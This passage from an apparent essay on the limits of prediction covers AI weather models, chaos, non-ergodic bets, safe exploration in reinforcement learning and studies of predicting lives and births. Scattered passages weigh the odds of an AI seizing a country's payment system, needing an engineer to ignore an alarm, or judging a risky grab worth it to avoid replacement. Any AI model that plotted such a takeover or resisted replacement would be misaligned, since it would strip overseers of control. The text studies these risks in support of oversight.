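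The adjusted forecasts had 86% less error after ten days than the originals, and the worst case improved by 77%. For a subset of 61 starts, Vonich and Hakim fitted the starting state to the following 32 days. Those forecasts remained better than chance for 33 days and above a common threshold for practical usefulness for 27.5 days. Vonich and Hakim conclude that the large-scale atmosphere must be at least this predictable, and that small errors may affect large patterns less than Lorenz thought.

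But no real forecaster could have made these forecasts, because the method requires knowing the weather of the following month. In GraphCast, small random errors double about once a day. By the horizon formula, a forecast for day 30 would then need an initial error about a billion times smaller than the error that makes a forecast useless, and weather stations don't measure that precisely. For fits longer than 14 days, Vonich and Hakim had to store numbers with more digits because the adjustments were too small for the usual format.

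The adjustments may have corrected flaws in GraphCast instead of errors in the weather data. To check this, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather, an AI model with a different design. The adjustments reduced its error at day four by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Some of this gap has other causes, such as Pangu-Weather being able to use only part of the adjusted data, but it still suggests that much of the improvement was specific to GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim added the average adjustment to every starting state, GraphCast's error fell by only 1–2%, so nearly all the benefit came from corrections particular to each day. The experiment is good evidence that the two-week limit is less well established than it appears in textbooks, but it doesn't provide a way to forecast beyond two weeks.

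### Forecasting better by leaving things out

AI weather models have improved real forecasts and now beat the best physics-based models on many measures. Early researchers had good reason to think this impossible. By one estimate, forecasting from past data alone would take $10^{30}$ years of records. That figure was for a method in which forecasters search the records for a day almost identical to today and see what happened next. Neural networks instead learn general patterns, and today's models do so from about 40 years of records.

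*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that these models also benefit from coarse training data. The data describe the atmosphere in large blocks and at intervals of hours, so they leave out the small, fast motions whose errors grow quickest. This is a form of coarse-graining, which means describing a system by its large-scale features without the fine detail.

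They tested the idea on Lorenz's 1990s toy model of the atmosphere, which has 8 slow variables for large weather patterns and 256 fast ones for small-scale motion. They trained twelve networks of the same design on different versions of the data. The networks trained on every variable at every time step behaved like the full system, including its rapid error growth, but forecast the slow variables about seven times worse than networks trained only on the slow variables at longer intervals. In these coarser networks, the Lyapunov exponent of the slow variables, which measures how fast small errors grow, was about one-eighth of its value in the full system.

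By the horizon formula, an exponent eight times smaller would make the horizon eight times longer. But a small exponent doesn't guarantee a skilful forecast, since a model that predicted the same weather every day would have no error growth and no skill. The coarse networks do well because they have learned how the fast variables affect the slow ones on average. A model that tracks each fast variable gets many of them wrong, and those mistakes spread to the large patterns the forecaster cares about.

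Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which comes in four versions that step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and the 1-hour version for only 2.0, and small errors grew much faster in the 1-hour version. Part of this drop may come simply from taking more steps, since each step adds some error and a five-day forecast takes 120 one-hour steps but only five 24-hour ones. Kieu had already found with a much simpler network that a single jump to the target date works better than many small steps, which fits either explanation. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also warn that the 1-hour version produces unrealistic small-scale variation. The toy atmosphere is therefore the better evidence for the cause, and Pangu-Weather mainly shows that the effect may matter in a real forecasting system.

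They also trained networks to run the weather backwards. Physics-based models fail at this almost immediately, because friction and mixing destroy information about the past and reversing them amplifies small errors. A coarse network could still usefully reconstruct the weather up to 6.5 days back, compared with 9.1 days ahead for forecasts. Evidently it had learned a smoother and more reversible system than the actual atmosphere.

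Leaving out the fast motions can mislead forecasters about how far ahead they can predict. Forecasters judge how certain they can be by running an ensemble, a set of forecasts that differ slightly in their starting state or in random choices along the way, and checking how far the results spread apart. Palmer describes a test in which researchers made the starting differences a thousand times smaller than usual. The differences still grew quickly in a physics-based model but not in Pangu-Weather. Anyone relying on Pangu-Weather alone would conclude, contrary to Lorenz, that much better measurements would extend forecasts a long way.

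Engineers design newer AI models specifically to produce realistic ensembles. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, September 2026) compared four of them with Europe's main physics-based ensemble. In all four, errors spread from small scales to large ones as they should, but the smallest errors did not show the rapid early growth they should have. The evidence is thin because all the forecasts started from a single date. Also, at a scale of about 400 km, three of the models began with about as much spread as they could ever have, so only the fourth had much room to show rapid growth, and it did not.

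Vonich and Hakim suggest that the missing error growth may not be a defect, because the real atmosphere may depend less on its small scales than physics-based models imply. Hassanzadeh and colleagues agree that an AI model isn't wrong merely because it disagrees with a physics-based one. But in their toy atmosphere, where the true behaviour is known, the coarse networks are the ones that get error growth wrong. To show that Vonich and Hakim are right about the actual weather, someone would have to find better starting states in real time, without knowing the outcome.

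### What hurricane forecasts gained

Hurricane forecasts show how much forecasting could still improve within the accepted limits. According to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), the company's WeatherNext model predicts a storm's path, strength and size three days ahead as accurately as earlier models did two days ahead. At the previous rate of progress, that improvement would have taken about a decade. The comparison used storms from 2023 and 2024, but the model has also done well in live use. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that up to early September 2026, the model's errors in predicting storms' paths were as much as 30% smaller at five days than those of the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. In October, conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head for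 southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model forecast a path to the western Florida Panhandle from the start, and the storm came ashore there (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*).

WeatherNext works with data on a 28 km grid, far coarser than specialised hurricane models use, and a smaller version with a 111 km grid also performs well. Google DeepMind says scientists do not yet fully understand why. The explanation from Hassanzadeh and colleagues may partly account for this, particularly for storm paths, because large-scale winds steer hurricanes. It explains less about a storm's strength, which depends on small-scale processes near the core. In predicting strength, the model presumably benefits from its training on records of almost 5,000 past storms, from which it could learn which large-scale conditions strong hurricanes form in.

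The progress is uneven. Lowry found that DeepMind's model only matched the official forecasts of storm strength. In 2025, the European forecasting centre's AI model predicted storm strength less accurately than a simple historical average would have. DeepMind's forecasts can also change sharply from one run to the next, as they did for Hurricane Lowell near Hawaii. Human forecasters deliberately change theirs gradually so that officials can plan evacuations. Officials may find a steady forecast easier to act on, even if it is slightly less accurate.

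None of these forecasts comes close to the two-week limit. Hurricane forecasters had been well short of what the atmosphere allows, and a better model closed part of the gap. A planner in any field where people forecast badly might make similar gains without exceeding any natural limit on prediction.

### Which forecasts the limit rules out

Chaos limits forecasts of a system's detailed path, such as which disk the ball will hit on its twentieth bounce or where a storm will be on a given afternoon next month. Greater intelligence extends such forecasts only slightly. Statistics and slow, large-scale features can remain predictable for much longer. For example, the US weather agency NOAA said it had predicted the very strong El Niño of 2026, a warming of the tropical Pacific, months in advance. El Niño tends to suppress Atlantic hurricanes and encourage Pacific ones, and NOAA's *Hurricane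 season wrap-up* (2026) describes a quiet Atlantic and above-average activity in the Pacific. Nobody could have predicted the path of any of those storms months ahead.

Probabilities are also useful beyond the point where a single forecast fails. Palmer reports that aid agencies now send food and medicine before a disaster if the forecast probability of extreme weather passes a preset threshold. Rare dangers are more likely to appear in an ensemble with more runs. In an ensemble of 50, an outcome with a 1% probability has about a 60% chance of not appearing. Google DeepMind's model produces a 15-day forecast in less than a minute, so it can be run 1,000 times, and such an outcome would appear in about ten of those runs. This helps only if the model generates rare events as often as they happen, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite several studies in which AI models struggled with unprecedented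 extremes.

A planner can also choose plans that depend less on what it can't foresee. Heninger observes that professional pinball players do this by catching the ball on a flipper and sending it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. An AI planning for an economy could likewise prefer policies that work regardless of which firms survive, and it could adjust them as results come in instead of forecasting everything at the start. It is harder to say whether that would be enough for a plan to seize power.

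The weather is an encouraging example for the finance ministry, but not a close one. Nobody can give the ministry a reliable $\lambda$ for its economy, so it can't calculate a horizon in years. Finding a good coarse description also takes data. The weather data that Kieu used contain 350,640 hourly snapshots of the whole globe over 40 years, all governed by the same physics. Forty years of quarterly national accounts contain only 160 data points, and the economy may have worked very differently when the early ones were recorded. An AI could add tax records and data from other countries, but it would still have far less evidence than a weather model has about which details it can safely leave out.

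Better data would give the AI only a small lead over the officials in detailed forecasts. The AI could gain a larger lead by finding a better description of the economy, as the weather models did for the atmosphere. A better model is also easier to share than a stream of secret measurements. Google DeepMind has published its hurricane model for anyone to use, including a small version that runs in a free online notebook. A ministry could require the AI to hand over its economic model along with the plan, so that officials could run the forecasts themselves and vary the assumptions. But their forecasts would miss whatever the model cannot simulate, so they would need a second model, built differently, to have much chance of noticing a disaster that the first one leaves out.

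## One-way changes and non-ergodic processes

AI weather models learned from about 40 years of daily weather, all of it governed by the same physics, and a forecaster who is wrong one day can try again the next. But if the finance ministry's plan bankrupts the country in year four, nobody can go back to year one with a better plan. People who think this makes economies impossible to plan often call them "non-ergodic". They use the term to mean at least four different things, which cause planners different problems.

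### Four meanings of one word

The idea comes from nineteenth-century physics. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, trace it to the question of whether a quantity's average over time matches its average over many copies of the same system. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, state the condition for an agent that receives a reward $r_t$ at each step:

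$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t^{(i)} \;=\; \lim_{N\to\infty}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_t^{(j)}$$

The left side follows one history, $i$, forever, and the right side takes a single moment, $t$, across a huge number of parallel histories. Fair coin tosses are ergodic because one person tossing a million times and a million people tossing once each will both get about half heads.

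Some economists call a world ergodic if its rules don't change. For the Nobel laureate Douglass North, such a world has a "stable underlying structure", so a theory that worked once will work again. North (1999), in *Dealing with a Non-Ergodic World*, gave the example of Venezuela, where he had been an adviser. In 1993 the economist Jeffrey Sachs said the country had turned the corner and escaped the disaster of a coup by Hugo Chávez, but Chávez won the presidency in December 1998. By North's account, attempts at reform there usually had almost the opposite of their intended effect. A ministry about to end a fuel subsidy may face a similar risk.

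The economist Paul Davidson built a critique of mainstream economics on the same idea. *A Response to John Kay's Essay on the State of Economics*, on the Institute for New Economic Thinking's website, sets out the critique. Mainstream models assume that past data reveal the probabilities of future events, but in a non-ergodic economy the data don't reveal them. The essay goes too far when it adds that in an ergodic world all future events are "already predetermined", like eclipses. A fair coin is ergodic, but nobody can predict the next toss. Rod O'Donnell's *Third contribution to the ergodic/nonergodic critique* (2016) makes a similar objection, using a simple ergodic model that lacks many of the properties Davidson's approach attributes to such models.

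A more radical claim is that the list of things that can happen keeps growing. Landgrebe and Smith make this claim in arguing that no fixed set of variables can describe a complex system for long. The biologist Stuart Kauffman has argued that evolution keeps producing organs and ways of life that nobody could have listed beforehand.

In reinforcement learning, which trains AI agents by trial and error, researchers usually use "ergodic" in a different sense, to describe an environment where an agent can get from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) describe this informally in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*: "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". A state that the agent can never leave is called a trap.

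The earlier example of a coin that somebody picks at random and then tosses forever shows how much these meanings can differ. Suppose this time that one coin is fair and the other two-headed. Before the pick, the probability of heads is 3/4 for every toss. The rules never change, and nothing new can happen. But the process is non-ergodic in the physicists' sense, because the long-run share of heads is never 3/4. It is 1/2 if the fair coin was picked and 1 if the two-headed coin was.

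Baumann and colleagues give a practical example in which a company may send a delivery robot to either a small town or a big city. The policy that does best on average across the two may be wrong for both, so the robot should learn a policy that suits the place it is in.

The other meanings also don't always apply to the same system. When a government changes its sales tax, it changes how people shop, but it can usually change the tax back. Checkmate is final even though chess has fixed rules and a fixed set of positions.

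The term "non-ergodic" is clearer if it refers only to the gap between averages, and the other problems are called changing rules, new possibilities and traps. Changing rules and new possibilities make a planner's model outdated, while a gap between averages or a trap can ruin a planner even if its model is perfect.

### A bet that ruins the typical player

The physicist Ole Peters has made one bet the standard example of the gap between average wealth and what a typical player ends up with. A player bets everything they own on a fair coin toss. Heads multiplies their wealth by 1.5, tails multiplies it by 0.6, and they play again with whatever they have. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so average wealth grows by 5% a round. But a head and a tail together multiply wealth by $1.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$, so a player who gets equal numbers of each loses 10% every two rounds, or about 5% a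 round.

For players who start with $100, this gives:

| Rounds | Average wealth | Typical (median) wealth | Players who are ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $110 | $90 | 25% |
| 10 | $163 | $59 | 38% |
| 100 | $13,150 | $0.52 | 14% |

After 100 rounds the typical player has about 0.5% of the stake left, while the average has grown more than a hundredfold. The difference comes from a few players who win enormous amounts. More than half of the average comes from the roughly one player in 62,000 who throws at least 71 heads.

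Like the coin picked at random, this process is non-ergodic and yet easy to model, since two numbers and a fair coin describe it completely. The model even shows how to win. If the player stakes only a fraction $\alpha$ of their wealth each time, it typically grows each round by a factor of

$$\sqrt{(1 + 0.5\alpha)(1 - 0.4\alpha)}$$

The long-run growth rate is highest, at about 0.6% a round, when the fraction staked, $\alpha$, is a quarter. Anyone who stakes more than half typically loses money. Peters and Adamou (2018) point out in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* that the rule of betting to maximise long-run growth, called the "Kelly criterion", dates from the 1950s.

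Sharing also works. If three players toss separate coins, pool their money after every round and divide it equally, their wealth typically grows by about 1.6% a round even though they stake everything. Peters and Gell-Mann accept that the average can matter to a large group that shares its resources. Countries can share some of their risks through loans and insurance, but not the risk of a disaster that strikes every country at once.

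The result also depends on whether gains and losses build on one another. Someone who bets a fixed dollar each time, winning 50 cents or losing 40, earns the average of 5 cents a round in the long run. Economic growth is more like the original bet, since each year starts from where the last one ended.

AI agents can lose money on the bet too. Reinforcement learning normally maximises the average reward over many possible histories. Baumann and colleagues report that PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, learned a less reckless policy than staking everything but still lost money over time. They describe three modified methods that learned to win, for example by rewarding growth along a single history. So far, researchers have tried these methods only on fairly simple tasks.

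The ministry's AI might test its plans on thousands of simulated decades and choose the one with the highest average income. That plan could do badly in most of the decades and very well in a few, and the average alone would not show this. Officials can check for the problem without forecasting anything themselves by asking for the median result and the share of runs that end in bankruptcy. These figures will be only as good as the simulations.

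### What economists object to

Peters uses the bet to argue more broadly that economists have misunderstood risk for three centuries. Under their standard theory, expected utility, a person should weight the value (utility) of each outcome by its probability and choose the option with the highest total. Peters and Adamou object that this total is an average over imagined worlds, only one of which will happen, and so may be unrelated to what a person experiences over time.

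Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, answer that expected utility requires no assumption about averages over time and applies equally well to a choice one person makes once. Any decision under uncertainty involves weighing outcomes that may never happen, and this doesn't require believing in parallel universes.

Expected utility can also explain why a sensible person refuses to stake everything on Peters's coin. Someone who values every doubling of their wealth equally has a logarithmic utility function, and the bet changes their expected utility by $\tfrac{1}{2}(\ln 1.5 + \ln 0.6) \approx -0.05$ a round. Peters and Adamou agree that when wealth multiplies, as it does here, a person with this utility function makes the same choices as someone maximising long-run growth. So the bet is a strong argument against maximising expected money, which few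 economists recommend, but a much weaker one against maximising expected utility.

Doctor and colleagues also give an example in which maximising growth is absurd. A person with $10,000 must choose between two processes that run for three rounds. Process A divides their wealth by 1,000 every round, leaving them with almost nothing. Process B multiplies it by 10 every round, except for a 1 in 10,000 chance each round of dividing it by $10^{200{,}000}$ instead. More than 99.9% of the time, B leaves them with $10 million. Yet A has a far higher long-run average growth rate, because B's rare loss is so extreme.

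Peters and Gell-Mann had already written that their methods offer little insight into gambles that happen only once. They consider such gambles unusual, since someone who loses a house today can't bet it tomorrow. That is a fair defence, but in making it they concede that the growth rate is a guide only over a long enough run. In the economists' example, B is the sensible choice over three rounds, and its disaster becomes more likely than not only after about 7,000.

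In a September 2026 version of their paper, Peters and Adamou still maintain that people who maximise expected utility will lose utility in the long run unless their utility function suits the way their wealth grows. They cite experiments in which people's attitude to risk changed when gains and losses multiplied instead of adding up. Doctor and colleagues examined an early one and suggested a simpler explanation, that multiplying bets are harder to work out and people avoid bets they don't understand. *Reply to "The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty"* (Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues, 2023) cites such experiments against later critics.

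The ministry doesn't have to choose between the two theories, because both imply that it should give great weight to outcomes from which the country could not recover.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Baumann and colleagues give their delivery robot a choice of two routes. The robot earns 100 points for a delivery and loses one for every time step. The safe route takes 20 steps, so it earns 80 points. The direct route takes 10 steps but goes through a crowd, where there is a 1% chance that somebody destroys the robot. The direct route is better for a single trip, with an average of about 89 points. But a robot that always takes it will average 99 deliveries, worth 8,910 points, before it is destroyed. A robot on the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip and keeps earning points.

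Baumann and colleagues use the example to show that averages mislead, but the mistake comes from looking only one trip ahead. Over any series of 23 or more trips, the safe route has the higher expected total of points. An ordinary average can therefore account for a trap if the planner knows the trap is there and looks far enough ahead.

A learning agent often doesn't know whether it can undo an action. Moldovan and Abbeel found that most exploration methods sent agents to the states they had visited least, on the assumption that they could always come back. A robot helicopter that crashes while learning to fly can't come back. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore required policies to be safe at a chosen level $\delta$, which means that whenever the operator ends the experiment, the agent can return to its starting state with a probability of at least $\delta$, given its beliefs about its surroundings.

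They also showed why three simpler rules fail, and each failure could happen to officials as easily as to robots.

A list of permitted actions is not enough, because an action may be safe once and dangerous when repeated. For example, a government can borrow abroad to get through one bad year, but perhaps not to get through ten.

Reversing a change also requires knowing which action would reverse it, not just that one exists. If riots follow the end of the fuel subsidy, officials may be sure that one of two measures, restoring the subsidy or paying cash to poor households, would calm the country. This is little help if they don't know which one, and the wrong choice would make things worse.

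Averaging over possible models is also unsafe. Suppose there is an even chance that a door is permanently locked. A model that averages the two cases treats the door as opening on half of all attempts, so it predicts that anyone who keeps trying will get out, when in fact anyone who goes in has an even chance of never getting out.

Deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method that works for every large problem. Moldovan and Abbeel used a stricter test that a computer can run quickly, but it rejects some safe policies. On simulated Martian terrain, their agent explored better than agents that ignored the danger. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, developed a method that needs less computation for a similar task, in which a rover starts from places known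 to be safe and cautiously extends its map.

How much harm a trap does depends on whether someone can restart the process. Simon notes that the standard way of training neural networks is non-ergodic, because a network can get stuck in a poor solution. Engineers accept this because they can restart the training. An AI can likewise bankrupt a simulated economy repeatedly and learn from each bankruptcy, but it learns only about the traps in the simulation.

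Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that an agent can't have both complete safety and a guarantee of finding the best policy everywhere. They consider agents that are certain to eventually act as well as their current situation allows, in any environment that a computer could simulate. They assume that the real environment offers no way to get almost perfect rewards forever. Then, with probability 1, every event that the agent could cause either happens or becomes permanently impossible for the agent to cause. An agent that could destroy itself therefore ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it can no longer do so.

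The proof first shows that an agent with a guarantee for every environment must keep trying everything. Suppose it tries some action 50 times and then gives up. There is a possible environment that has looked exactly the same so far, but where a 51st attempt would bring perfect rewards forever. The guarantee covers that environment too, so the agent has to try again, and the same reasoning applies after every later attempt. If each attempt carries a risk of destruction of at least $\varepsilon$, the chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows.

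The theorem gives no timescale and doesn't apply to an agent that gives up the guarantee, so it doesn't mean that every capable AI will destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that can take a certain half point at each step or press a button that may one day start giving a full point forever. At first, one press is worth the risk. After a failed press at step 100, the agent puts the chance that the button will ever work at under 1% and has no reason to press it again. If the button would have started working at step 101, the agent never finds out. An AI that plans cautiously for an economy will also miss some good policies, but its overseers may find that acceptable.

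Cohen and colleagues propose letting a mentor do the exploring. Their agent, Mentee, plans for itself but hands over control to the mentor, who could be a human, when it has a lot to learn. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and almost stops handing over control. The mentor must not cause a disaster but doesn't need to be able to recognise every disaster in advance, a difference Cohen and colleagues think is important. People avoid many dangerous sequences of actions simply because the sequences are complicated and unfamiliar. If an AI proposed one, an official might not notice the danger and could approve a plan they would never have thought of themselves.

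### Who gets only one attempt

Some plans include an irreversible step. A government might give up its currency, or an AI might try to seize control of a country's payment system. The planner can prepare by studying similar cases, running simulations and testing parts of the plan on a small scale. But the step itself is the first full-scale test, so any effect that appears only at full scale will come as a surprise.

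People do sometimes succeed at the first attempt. Simon mentions DART, the spacecraft that NASA deliberately crashed into an asteroid in 2022, as evidence that good enough approximations are often available. That mission had one chance and hit its target, but the physics was well known and the asteroid couldn't change course in response. An AI that moved against a government would have no equally well-understood theory to rely on, and the government could respond to its actions.

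Overseers have a similar problem when they try to learn from experience. Air travel became safe partly because investigators studied every crash, which was possible because the industry survived each one. Overseers can't study a catastrophe that leaves them unable to look back, so the absence of one from their history doesn't show whether the danger was large or small. Officials have no past AI takeover to study, but they can learn from near misses and from other countries' bankruptcies. They can also test the AI, although tests reveal little about very rare failures.

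Whether this hurts the AI or its overseers more depends largely on what happens after a failure. If a failed attempt to seize power leads to the AI's shutdown and to better defences, the AI has only one attempt and must make it with an untested plan. If the AI can fail unnoticed, or if other AIs can try after it, the overseers are worse off because they have to stop every attempt. With a 5% chance of success each time, 14 independent attempts make at least one success more likely than not. Early detection is therefore very valuable, because it can limit the AIs to a single attempt.

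The planner's ignorance doesn't necessarily protect anyone, because a failed attempt to seize the payment system could do as much damage as a successful one. Poor odds also wouldn't deter every AI. An AI that expected its operators to replace it next month might think a 5% chance of success worth taking.

Overseers have the advantage that they can usually say no. A ministry that refuses to give up its currency this year can still give it up next year, but one that agrees may be unable to go back. When waiting does little harm, officials only need to find the steps in the plan that can't be reversed, which is easier than forecasting its tenth year, though not always easy. But in a bank run, the harm from a week's delay can be as irreversible as the harm from a bad decision. Some changes also become irreversible too gradually for anyone to notice. If the AI runs the tax office for five years,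 there may be nobody left who knows how to run it, even though no official decided to make the arrangement permanent.

In the ministry's plan, the tax changes and the retraining scheme are fairly easy to reverse, so the AI could try them out and learn from mistakes. Officials could reasonably ask for much stronger evidence before construction starts on the ports, which are not easy to undo. The fuel subsidy is harder to classify. The ministry could restore it within a week, but that might not restore the public's trust, and neither the AI nor the officials can test in advance how millions of people will react.

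## How predictable people and societies have proved

Nobody can test beforehand how millions of people will react to the end of a fuel subsidy, but social scientists have measured how well they can predict people in easier cases. Some have tried to forecast individual lives from thousands of facts about each person. Others have given separate groups the same choices under the same conditions and checked whether the results matched.

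### Forecasting a childhood

In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams tried to predict how children born in large American cities around 2000 would be doing at age 15. The teams had 12,942 pieces of information about each family, which interviewers had collected between the child's birth and age nine. They had to predict six outcomes, including the child's school grades and the family's material hardship.

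The organisers scored the predictions by $R^2$, which compares a model's squared errors with those of somebody who guesses the average every time:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is what happened to family $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction and $\bar{y}$ is the average in the data the model learned from. A perfect model scores 1, one that does no better than predicting the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* reports that the best score for school grades was 0.19. The formula squares the errors, so a score of 0.19 means the typical error was only about 10% smaller than if the team had predicted the average grade for every child.

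Researchers then interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed. The best model had predicted an average grade of 3.15, on a scale from 1 to 4, for a boy they call Charles, but his average was 1.75. That term he had taken his online classes in the basement, where he often played video games, and his grades recovered once his mother noticed. A girl they call Bella had a settled childhood but dropped out of high school after her father died. Both events happened too late for a survey at age nine to record them.

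The Challenge covered only six outcomes, which might have been unusually hard to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) therefore used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, including whether the child had taken honours courses and whether the home was dark inside. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome and picked the most promising. The median $R^2$ was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average.

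They also compared each chosen model with a simple one that used only the fact most closely correlated with the outcome. The median gain from the extra facts and computing was 0.01. It was only 0.06 among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, and the simple model did better for 31% of outcomes. The gain was larger for a teenager's height, where the full procedure scored 0.62 and a model using only the child's sex scored 0.33. But the simple model also scored 0.62 when Cantrell and colleagues added the child's height ranking at age nine.

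Household income is the outcome closest to what the finance ministry wants to raise, and it was among the ten most predictable, with an $R^2$ of 0.53 over six years. This is presumably because most families who were well off when the child was nine were still well off six years later. The ministry could use such a forecast to identify households that will need help, but not to work out how to make them richer.

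These low scores don't prove that lives are inherently unpredictable. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, point out that the models may have had too little data or lacked important facts. The Challenge had three times as many facts about each family as families, which makes it hard for any model to learn which facts matter. Adolescence is also an unsettled time of life. In a study of Americans in their forties, models predicted hourly wages with a score of 0.53, though total income and employment remained hard to predict.

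Cantrell and colleagues also used only conventional methods that were available in standard software when they began. They have so far analysed half of the families and are keeping the rest for a final check. In one way their test was easier than real forecasting, because they trained and tested the models on different children of the same age and period. The ministry's AI would have to predict one decade using data from the one before.

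Newer methods may do better. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) rewrote the life histories of about 65,000 Germans as text and used them to train a language model that had already learned a great deal about human lives from other writing. It beat older methods on every type of task, and scored three times as high as the best of them at predicting both what would happen to someone and when. That score may still be low if the older methods scored poorly, and a language model did not beat older methods when researchers tried to predict births in the Netherlands.

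### Who will have a child

*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 147 researchers used data up to 2020 to try to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. In one part, researchers used a detailed survey that included 1,382 people whose outcomes were known. In the other, a smaller group of them used government records of the taxes, jobs, education, homes and relatives of about six million people.

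Most people don't have a child in any given three years, so a model that always answered "no" would be right 85% of the time on the registers. The organisers therefore used the F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of predicted parents who did have a child, and recall is the share of actual new parents whom the model found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

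| | Survey | Registers |
|---|---|---|
| People who had a child | 22% | 15% |
| Precision of the best model | 91% | 55% |
| Recall of the best model | 66% | 64% |
| F1 score of the best model | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Estimated ceiling for F1 | 0.86–0.94 | 0.88–0.96 |

Both winners scored about three times as high as a simple model based on facts such as age, education and whether the person had a partner. That comparison overstates their success, because the simple model did worse than predicting a child for everyone. It scored 0.25 on the survey and 0.19 on the registers, where predicting a child for everyone would have scored 0.36 and 0.26.

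The survey's lead over the registers is partly due to its higher share of new parents, which makes a high F1 score easier to reach. After Sivak and colleagues corrected for this, the best survey model scored 0.63, still no worse than the best register model. So about a thousand survey responses were at least as useful for training a model as records on four million people.

The survey's main advantage was asking people whether and when they wanted a child. A model using only those answers scored 0.64, and most competitors' models did no better. More records didn't make up for the lack of this question in the registers, since the best register model improved very little beyond about 100,000 people. A fine-tuned language model and a neural network designed for life histories both scored 0.57 on the registers, slightly below the winner, which used a standard method based on decision trees.

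This evidence is relevant to the idea that an AI could predict a population by reading all its records. It suggests that an AI that asks people about their plans may learn more than one that has only their tax files. A widely used chatbot is well placed to ask, but so is a ministry that can run a survey.

### How high the ceiling is

A low score can't tell researchers how much better they might do. Sivak and colleagues estimated a ceiling by simulating births in which chance was the only thing a model could get wrong:

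1. They created simulated people by copying the age, partnership status and wish for a child of real women in the survey.
2. Everyone with a partner who wanted a child within three years tried to conceive every month. Chance decided whether they conceived and whether the pregnancy led to a birth, with probabilities taken from medical research.
3. Nobody else had a child, apart from a few people whose contraception failed. These accounted for between 1% and 17% of births, because about 17% of Dutch births are unplanned but not all of those result from failed contraception.
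4. They fitted a model to some of the simulated people, using age, partnership and the wish for a child, and tested it on the others.

The model's inputs included everything that affected the births except the random events, so its F1 score was the highest possible. With few contraceptive failures, the score was 0.94 for the survey and 0.96 for the registers. With many, it fell to 0.86 and 0.88.

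The ceiling could be too high, because nobody in the simulation changes their mind, splits up or puts off having a child after losing a job, all of which would make real births harder to predict. It could also be too low, because some of what the simulation treats as luck may be predictable. For example, medical tests could show that certain couples are less likely to conceive. Sivak and colleagues acknowledge this, but they think much of the variation will remain unpredictable in practice because nobody will collect data on every cycle and every cell.

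So nobody knows whether the gap between 0.76 and the ceiling can be closed, or how. Very different methods reached similar scores and failed on many of the same people. On the registers, the five best models all missed the same 21% of new parents, and combining models didn't help. This suggests that the data lacked something important, and that a more sophisticated algorithm would have gained little from the same records.

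### Totals are easier than individuals

The ministry rarely needs to know which people will have a child. It needs to know how many school places to build. Suppose that 100,000 adults each have a 15% chance of having a child within three years, independently of each other. The expected number of new parents is 15,000, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{100{,}000 \times 0.15 \times 0.85} \approx 113$$

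The true number will then be within about 1.5% of the forecast 95% of the time, even if nobody can predict anything about any individual. Cantrell and colleagues found a weaker version of this effect within individual lives. Predictions of scales that combined several survey answers, such as one for material hardship, had a median $R^2$ of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for other outcomes, because some of the random variation in the separate answers cancels out.

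The calculation fails if the 15% changes. If a recession lowers it to 13%, the forecast is 2,000 too high, and a larger population doesn't help because everyone's chance has moved in the same direction. An AI that forecasts totals well must still predict recessions and other events that change the rate.

*Beyond Static Responses* (2025) cites studies in which language models matched or beat experts at forecasting results in the social and behavioural sciences. It also warns that the models often miss interaction effects, where one factor changes the effect of another. An AI might therefore correctly predict the effect of a retraining scheme on its own, but not its effect when a fuel subsidy ends in the same year.

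A plan to seize power may depend much more on individuals. If it needs one particular engineer to ignore an alarm, a good estimate of what engineers do on average isn't enough. The AI could approach a hundred engineers instead, but any of them might report it.

### The same songs in eight worlds

Totals also become harder to predict when people copy each other. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, using a music website where 14,341 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

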